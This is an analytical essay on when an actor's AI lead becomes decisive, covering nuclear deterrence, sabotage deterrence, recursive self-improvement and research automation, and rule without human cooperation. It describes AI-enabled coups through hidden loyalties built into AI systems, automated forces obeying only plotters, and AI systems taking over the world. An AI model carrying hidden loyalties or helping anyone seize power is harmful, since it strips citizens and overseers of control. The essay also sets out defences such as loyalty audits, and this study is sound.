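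Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks nuclear weapons would not protect a country that fell far behind in AI. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he uses the Gulf War to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army and lost overwhelmingly. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a short period, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only about conventional armies.

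Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could prevail in conflicts below the nuclear level, but its rival's nuclear deterrent would still work. A state might gain a strategic monopoly through weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly finds that deterrence may survive in some scenarios and fail in others.

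Defeating an army is easier than imposing a political order. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and its later war in Iraq, but failed to secure the governments it wanted. He doubts that the United States could build a decisive AI soon enough, which he treats as a separate question from whether such an AI is possible. His standard for "decisive" is strict because it requires a country to be able to impose its values on others at an acceptable moral cost, so an actor with fewer scruples would need a smaller lead.

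### How quickly could armed forces use it?

AI can design a weapon faster than factories can produce it. Pimpale summarises the critics' view that new weapons need slow inputs such as energy and physical experiments, and may fail when soldiers first use them in the field. *Against racing to AGI* adds that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a country with better designs could still lose to one that can build more weapons.

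If the leader needs five years to put a new weapon into service, and its rival is six months behind in design and needs just as long, the leader would have the weapon to itself for only six months. While the leader was deploying it, the rival could watch and prepare.

But slow procurement also holds back defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century. If AI made it possible to track submarines, the navy could not redesign its fleet in a few months, and it isn't clear that any modification would solve the problem.

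The delay therefore helps whichever side needs less new hardware. Building a million drones would be slow, but hacking into a rival's command network might require no factories. The absorption objection is strong against the idea that AI will win by inventing better tanks and aircraft, but much weaker against attacks that rely mostly on software.

### Would rivals allow the lead to grow?

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power, but expect other states to act to prevent this. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state knows that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give it control over them. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Pimpale thinks both would be fairly easy at present, because frontier AI development is poorly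 protected.

This form of deterrence works only if rivals detect a dangerous project in time. In Bostrom's example, they would have to act within a few months, on uncertain evidence about a system in someone else's data centre. A state that could hide its best models or spread its computing across many sites would be harder to stop. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the right stabilising measures could make the resulting threats a source of deterrence.

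Theft would also shorten the lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current cybersecurity cannot prevent states from stealing models. A stolen model gives a rival the leader's abilities at once, though the rival still needs enough chips to run it at scale.

If the sabotage argument is right, a lead becomes dangerous before it is decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival and accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent one state from gaining powerful AI. They would act on their estimate of the lead, which could be wrong. A threshold meant to prevent war would therefore have to be well below the level at which the leader could win.

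### How large have measured leads been?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American advantages in resources have not produced a lasting lead in AI capability, mainly because AI computation has become more efficient. It says the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, though Epoch AI's figures for clusters give about half that ratio. It also puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

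The paper relies partly on the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which reported scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The best US model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over the same period, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, fell from 8.0% to 1.7%. The two highest-rated models were 0.7% apart, down from 4.9% a year earlier.

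Chatbot Arena's scores work like Elo ratings. A 1.7% difference on scores near 1,400 is about 24 points, which means users would prefer the leading model's answer 53 times in 100. Kokotajlo's test for countries at war was a gap of 400 points.

These measurements are from early 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since, so today's gaps may be quite different. The votes also reflect what users like in a conversation, which is weak evidence of a model's ability to design weapons or break into military networks. A more recent comparison of open and closed models is consistent with these measurements, but it covers only a few benchmarks. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, came out about five months after Grok 4 and matched it on several tests.

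Public comparisons also miss models that a developer has not released. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and keep their innovations to themselves. If that happened, the measured gap could stay small, or even shrink, while the real one grew.

### Has anyone put a number on "decisive"?

Several writers have estimated how large a lead would be decisive, but none based their estimate on a model of a war or the properties of a particular weapon. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 20 to 30 years comes from a single conflict. He also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, since those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Kokotajlo reached his range of 0.3 to 3 years by dividing his historical guess of 30 years by someone else's guess about how much progress would accelerate.

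In his review, he thinks a single corporation would probably have a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He does not explain how he arrived at this figure. A 30% share is more demanding than a short lead in time but well below the majority that his critics said a project would need.

In *Superintelligence 7*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book opened by KatjaGrace (2014), a participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the world produces. Christiano noted that this was still only a modest fraction, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

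The participant who quoted the estimate thought it too high, because a project might need to outmatch only a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it, but he agreed that a very fast rise in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. The required multiple also falls as budgets rise, so a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

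## Does sole possession of automated AI research put an actor out of reach?

If a company's software efficiency doubled every six months, a hundredfold gain would take more than three years, and its rivals would be improving too. Automated AI research is a candidate threshold because it might give one company such a gain in months.

The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines and so cause an intelligence explosion. People now call the process recursive self-improvement. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some writers use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only for fully autonomous growth.

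Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish being able to automate research from doing so. They call research automatable when AI, working on its own and at equal cost, can improve the technology at least as much as human researchers do. A company could reach this threshold and still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption, so a regulator who counted those researchers could miss the change.

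### How AI researchers could speed up AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the most detailed case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company automated its research and then got no more chips. They call such acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expect that figure to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top human researcher, this workforce would be far larger than the human one now improving the best models. Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and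 guess that automated researchers might do it in a month or two.

The first automated researchers might be much less productive. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to remove this handicap within months or a few years.

Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month.

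Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. One AI writes the first 2 papers in two months. The chips can then run two AIs, which write the next 6 papers in three months, and after that four AIs, which write the next 18 in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If the requirement instead grew from 2 papers to 3 and then 4.5, the doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. An endless series of such doublings would take only eight months in total.

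Eth and Davidson summarise the contest in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research anyone has ever done on the problem. For software to double, this total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to the level of the software, so the workforce is twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling. The time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is therefore

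2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r = 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last, so software improves at a steady exponential rate. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take roughly 24, 19, 15 and 12 days, and software is 100 times better in under four months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so after a first doubling of a month, the next four take roughly 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

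At r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely good software in less than five months. No set of chips can run infinitely good software, so r must fall below 1 before then. Progress can still be fast in a fizzle. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together.

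### Is r above 1?

Nobody can measure r for automated researchers yet, so Eth and Davidson look at how quickly software improved in the past as the number of human researchers grew. Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI. The last column below shows the formula's result for each estimate.

| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.82 (1.19 to 0.67) |
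| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 0.59 |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson's best guess | About 1 to 4 | 1.00 to 0.59 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant field, because it uses deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Its estimates range from a clear fizzle to a rapid explosion. They also concern how efficiently researchers can train a system, while the argument depends mainly on how efficiently a company can run one. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting authors on papers. The chess, linear programming and logic programs did not use deep learning. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the estimate for algorithms in general, which divides a typical efficiency gain of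 28% a year by the 7% annual growth in American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson settle on a higher range for r than the image recognition figure alone would support, for two reasons. Developers also improve models after training, such as by giving them tools or better instructions, and these gains multiply those from better training. New software can also do things that older software could not do at any price, which efficiency measurements miss. They think each factor might double r. Both adjustments are guesses, and a best-guess range that starts at 1 gives only moderate support to the claim that automation would cause an explosion.

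How long r stays above 1 depends on how much room for improvement remains. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs around 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. In 2025, developers used close to 10^26 operations to train the largest models, so training might become at least 100 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and nothing suggests that humans are the limit.

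### What could stall the feedback

The formula assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and the scenario holds the number of chips fixed. If AI labour and experimental compute matter equally, twice as many AI researchers with the same chips would do only 1.41 times as much useful research. At r = 1.5, each doubling of software would then take 12% longer than the last, instead of 21% less time. An explosion would require r > 2 rather than r > 1. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of model development costs. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, r would have to exceed 3.

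Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop failures early and learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But experiments on small models may be a poor guide to much larger ones, so the experiments that matter may grow as the frontier advances. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

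Training time also limits the pace. If a new generation needs three months of training, progress cannot continue at one doubling every two weeks. A company could use its efficiency gains to shorten training, and two doublings would cut a three-month run to about three weeks. But that would only produce the same model sooner, so the company has to divide each gain between faster training and a more capable model.

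Adding researchers may also bring less than a proportional gain, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Ten people working for a month usually achieve less than one person working for ten months. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to suffer less from this, as they can share memories and coordinate more easily. But Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues, in a July 2026 report that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, that limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated research.

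AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one vastly more efficient but cannot improve the other, total efficiency can at most double. They call the result a "growth spurt" and think one is likely, because AI improves most quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check. For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at writing code, mathematics and optimisation but slowly at work that is harder to check. A company with that lead would not necessarily be able to outproduce or outfight anyone.

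### Would a rival three months behind ever catch up?

An explosion would put the leader out of reach only if its rivals did not soon start their own. Suppose two companies have the same chips and equally good software. One automates its research, and its first doubling takes a month. The other automates its research three months later, and for simplicity its software does not improve until then. The formula gives the leader's advantage in software.

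| Time since the leader automated | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, when the rival automates | 5 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 4 months | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 94 to 1 |
| 6 months | 2.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 | Beyond the formula's range |
| 12 months | 1.7 to 1 | 8 to 1 | Beyond the formula's range |

When r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks as soon as the rival starts, although the leader stays three months ahead. When r is above 1, the advantage grows enormously until the leader nears the limit of what its chips can do. The rival reaches the same limit about three months later. Automated research could therefore give the leader a vast lead, but the lead would last only a few months unless the leader used that time to stop its rival from catching up.

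Forethought suggests several ways a company might do that. Its far better demonstrations could attract the money to buy most of the world's AI chips, or it could outbid rivals because its software earned more from each chip. It could also lobby for regulation that favoured it, or sabotage competitors' projects with cyberattacks. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, competitors begin their own intelligence explosions within months of the leader, Apex AI, so Apex never has the technology to itself for long. But it uses its early lead to win three of the nine seats on the government council that takes over American AI development, and to supply the council's security systems and AI advisers, and its influence grows from there.

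Rivals may start close behind. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the major American laboratories all automating their research at once, with the effective workforce of each growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In that case, nobody would have sole possession at the start. But at a high r, even a gap of a few weeks could briefly matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

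Theft would narrow the gap much more than independent discovery would. Suppose the rival in the example steals the leader's software in the third month but has only half as many chips. At r = 1.5, the leader's software would be 4 times better than the rival's a month later, instead of 94 times better. The leader would so have a strong reason to secure its systems before automating anything.

An actor could also pull away from its rivals without automating AI research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines its title phrase as a situation in which the gap between leader and follower keeps widening, so that the follower becomes less and less able to compete. In simulations that cover a wide range of assumptions, competition settles into one of two patterns. Either the gap closes because followers imitate the leader and rapid expansion is difficult, or the feedback from being ahead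 passes a critical strength and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This feedback can come from customers' use of a system, which provides data to improve it, or from profits that pay for more infrastructure. RAND also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback now, while AI does only part of it. They multiply three quantities, and AI progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips if the product is greater than 1:

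return to research × extra research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1.

The return to research plays the same role as r. The paper puts this return at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and finds that the third quantity is about 6.5, so each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research a company can do, which requires each point to increase that amount by about 15%.

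The paper then roughly estimates how much each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. If staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take roughly 35% longer than the one before it.

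The 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, which an average over the whole period would hide. The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below the 9% estimate. METR's researchers conclude that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

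Full automation would strengthen the feedback. Apart from the limits on experiments, research effort would then double whenever software did, and the three-part condition would reduce to r > 1. The paper's estimate of r, the return, is about 1, almost exactly at that threshold.

### How could anyone tell that an actor had crossed the line?

The share of code written by AI is the easiest part of research automation to measure. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. But a laboratory could automate all its programming and still depend on people to decide what to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that research assistance, however extensive, is not evidence of sustained self-improvement, which requires improvements from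 one cycle to increase the capacity to make improvements in the next. An analyst also has to specify how much humans still do and at which points.

Tests on real research problems give a better idea of what AI can do alone, and the results are modest. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. According to The Decoder, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the lower branches. If that remains true, automated research will bring rapid, easy gains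 and then slow down, and slower rivals can then catch up.

Companies' spending suggests that their researchers find the agents increasingly useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The steepest rise began in late July, and Willison guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

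The companies have begun to publish more direct measures. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Both companies describe automation well short of the threshold.

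A percentage such as Anthropic's gives late warning, because automation has most of its effect as the share of automated tasks nears 100%. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of research tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. By the same reasoning, automating 26% of tasks would raise the effort on the rest by only about a third, automating half would double it, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold. A company could go from 26% to 50% with little visible effect, then speed up greatly between 90% and 99%.

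Some laboratories set thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, the policies that commit them to extra precautions once a model becomes capable enough. The highest category in OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider this threshold met if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024 and that pace lasted several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level at which AI can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

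These thresholds depend on whether a model is dangerous, regardless of who else has a similar one, so a company could cross them without being ahead of anyone. OpenAI's second test would also be slow. In the three-month example, a company at r = 1.5 that waited three months to confirm its acceleration would by then have software 18 times better than when it began.

The clearest sign would be software that improved faster and faster while staff and chips stayed the same. Outsiders cannot currently see this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their software efficiency is growing, how they split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. They found almost no data on company spending on running AI researchers. The leader in automated research could therefore cross the threshold before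 its competitors or any government noticed.

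## When could an actor rule without other people's cooperation?

Several writers treat control of AI as dangerous once it lets a ruler govern without other people's cooperation. A laboratory that had fully automated its research could dismiss its researchers and lose nothing. If a ruler could do the same with soldiers, officials, engineers and workers, those people could no longer limit the ruler by refusing to cooperate.

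This threshold is attractive because it describes the danger itself. A large share of the world's chips is only a sign that someone might be able to overcome resistance, while a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation has already removed the most common form of resistance, which is refusing to cooperate. The threshold also doesn't depend on how far ahead anyone is. A president could cross it by automating the army with AI that every other country also had. Twenty governments could cross it in the same year, and each would endanger its own population even if none could dominate another.

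### Why coups have needed many people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Today such a group would need many soldiers and officials to take part, but with advanced AI a head of state could replace them with systems loyal to nobody else. The heads of an AI project could instead secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others deploy, or reserve the most powerful capabilities for their own use. Davidson explains the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

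Political scientists often describe a coup as a coordination problem, as Naunihal Singh does in *Seizing Power* (2014). Each officer wants to be on the winning side, but which side wins depends on what the other officers do. Suppose an officer who joins a successful coup gains 1, one who joins a failed coup loses 9, and one who stays out gets 0. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. Every officer faces the same choice, so a plot can fail even if most of them privately support it. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for example by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won.

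Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, according to 80,000 Hours. Officers there have good reason to expect their colleagues to refuse to take part, because military training teaches loyalty to the constitution and courts, legislatures and regional governments would also have to give way. These protections work only while plotters need other people's cooperation.

Automated forces would reduce the number of officers plotters have to persuade. Suppose a capital has 100 units of equal strength and a coup succeeds if 60 of them take part. The plotters control every automated unit, and human officers command the rest.

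| Automated units | Officers the plotters must still win over | Share of the remaining officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

If taking power requires 60 military units, automating the first 20 lowers the share of remaining officers who must join by only 10 percentage points, but automating another 40 means none of them need to. Joining would also look safer to the remaining officers because they would know the automated units will obey. A real takeover could require far fewer than 60 units, since 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

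All of this assumes that the automated units obey only the plotters. If engineers had trained them to refuse unlawful orders, or if they acted only when several officeholders agreed, a government that replaced its soldiers could still face refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Autocrats already take a similar precaution by maintaining rival security forces that watch one another. Analysts would therefore learn little from counting military robots unless they also knew whose orders the robots followed.

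### What governments get from their citizens

Someone who seizes power still has to govern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law, which keeps institutions at least loosely tied to what people will accept.

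*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes what could happen when that dependence ends. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people because the state gets its money from those resources. Drago and Laine expect powerful actors to lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. Employers now offer better conditions to keep staff who might leave, and governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Both would lose these reasons if AI systems earned the money.

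An invented example shows how the incentive could reverse. Suppose a government could save 5% of its budget by neglecting schools and hospitals, but doing so would eventually cut the taxes it collects from people's work and spending by a quarter. If those taxes supply 80% of its revenue, it loses 20% of its revenue to save 5% of its budget. If they supply only 10%, it loses 2.5% and comes out ahead. It breaks even when they supply 20%, which would be a natural threshold in this example. That figure depends entirely on the assumed savings and losses.

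Political scientists call states that live largely on unearned income *rentier states*. Harvard's Belfer Center, drawing on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, gives three conditions for such income: it comes from outside the economy, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government. AI profits would meet the second condition but not necessarily the others. A company selling AI at home would earn its money from the country's own people and firms, and receive it before the government could tax it. Its managers might then have the bargaining power that taxpayers have now. AI profits would most resemble oil income if the government owned the AI systems, or if the systems earned most of their income abroad.

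Experience with oil income is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. The Gulf monarchies have long shared their wealth with citizens by giving them government jobs. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, finds that tighter budgets and growing populations now keep many young people out of these jobs, leaving them to compete with low-paid migrant workers. He argues that they form a new and politically important class, and connects their exclusion to unrest in the region since the late 2000s. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can therefore still face pressure from them. But the Gulf rulers have relied on human police and soldiers, so their experience doesn't show what citizens could do against an automated security service.

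Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could happen without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on human decisions could lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. People could lose control of their institutions without any person gaining it, which would be a different danger from rule by one actor. Sharing out the profits of AI would not necessarily solve the problem, because citizens who lived on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

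### Coercion, administration, revenue and upkeep

Rulers need other people to enforce their orders, run the state, pay for it, and maintain the physical systems that everything else relies on. AI could end these four kinds of dependence at different times. The first three indicators in the table come from Kulveit and colleagues, and the last comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR.

| Dependence | Who can refuse now | What would end it | Possible indicator |
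|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Soldiers, police, intelligence officers | Weapons and surveillance systems that obey the ruler alone | The role of AI in the security services |
| Administration | Officials, judges, tax inspectors | AI systems that write, interpret and apply the rules | The role of AI in lawmaking and the courts; the complexity of legislation |
| Revenue | Workers, consumers, taxpayers | AI income large enough to replace taxes on people | Labour's share of national income, and AI's share as a separate figure |
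| Upkeep | Engineers, miners, electricians, factory workers | Robots that can run and repair the whole supply chain | The number of people needed to keep the AI systems going |

Administration might be the first area where an actor could do without people's cooperation, because most of the work is done at desks and needs no robots. A government could also stop depending on its officials while still employing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Replacing the workers who generate revenue would take longer, since it depends on companies across the economy adopting AI. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

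Refusals to cooperate also take effect at different speeds. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government in a day, while a tax strike might take months to empty the treasury. If factories stopped selling chips to a ruler, and 10% of the ruler's working chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years. But power station operators could cut off the chips' electricity within hours.

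### Could AI maintain itself?

Cotra proposed a test for upkeep in January 2026. She defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, with their supporting chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems might at first multiply by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build the power stations and data centres to run them, and repair everything that wore out.

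Cotra's test doesn't quite fit a human ruler, because she designed it for the risk that AI systems seize power for themselves. A ruler could manage with machines that maintained themselves without multiplying, but would also need food and medicine, which AI systems would not.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

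Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is about robots. Lee points out that human hands can feel and adjust their grip far better than current robots can, and that a human body lasts for decades while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Six years ago he thought sidewalk delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and keep a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and that AI progress will fix this. She also thinks AI much more intelligent than people might develop tiny self-replicating machines, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

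Practical knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on these skills, because TSMC cannot make chips fast enough to meet demand. She also expects future systems to be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

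Even good robots would take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects and can't simply be copied like software. Cotra estimates that factories currently make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee's estimate of how many robots it would take to replace human workers starts at 100 million. Breakdowns would lengthen that time, while specialised machines and growth faster than doubling would shorten it.

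### Measuring dependence on people

Because self-sufficiency is a late milestone, Cotra also suggests tracking how many people are needed to keep existing AI systems running. Her guess is tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks, because a threat that requires a million people is very different from one that requires a thousand. If only thousands or hundreds were needed, a small group of willing or coerced workers could be enough.

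If a ruler needs the cooperation of 30 million people today and that number halves every year, it will fall below 1,000 in 15 years. To fall that far in ten years, it would have to halve every eight months. But the number doesn't measure how easily the ruler could replace each person. A thousand engineers with rare skills could have much more power to refuse than ten million labourers who follow instructions through an earpiece, if others can take the labourers' places.

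In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes another measure, the share of its output a sector would lose if everyone in it stopped working. In every major sector this has always been 100%. Even modern tractors and harvesters, for example, would stand idle. *Adequacy* is her term for the point where the loss first drops below 100%. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output.

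The same scale could apply to a police force or a ministry. Suppose a police force could keep 30% of its effectiveness if every officer refused to work. This would count as adequacy but probably fall well short of parity. It might be enough to control scattered protests but not to put down an armed revolt across a province. A ruler's independence therefore depends on both how much the machines can do and how strong the opposition is.

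None of these measures has an agreed danger level. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question. Governments also have no reason to test directly whether they still need people, for example by sending an entire police force home. Cotra similarly expects nobody to notice when AI first becomes able to do AI research on its own, because no company would hand over its research when AI could only barely do it. She also expects a period in which a few people still work throughout the AI supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them.

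Employment figures could understate or overstate how much a ruler still needs other people's cooperation. Drago and Laine expect companies to freeze entry-level hiring first and then lay off people at progressively higher levels. Junior jobs would therefore fall early, while the generals and senior officials whose refusal matters most might keep their posts until much later. A government might also keep a full staff whose approval had become a formality. The only conclusive test would be a mass refusal that failed, and by then the ruler would already have crossed the threshold.

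### Would partial automation be enough?

A ruler may not need to be completely independent of other people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. The same reasoning applies to a person who controls such systems.

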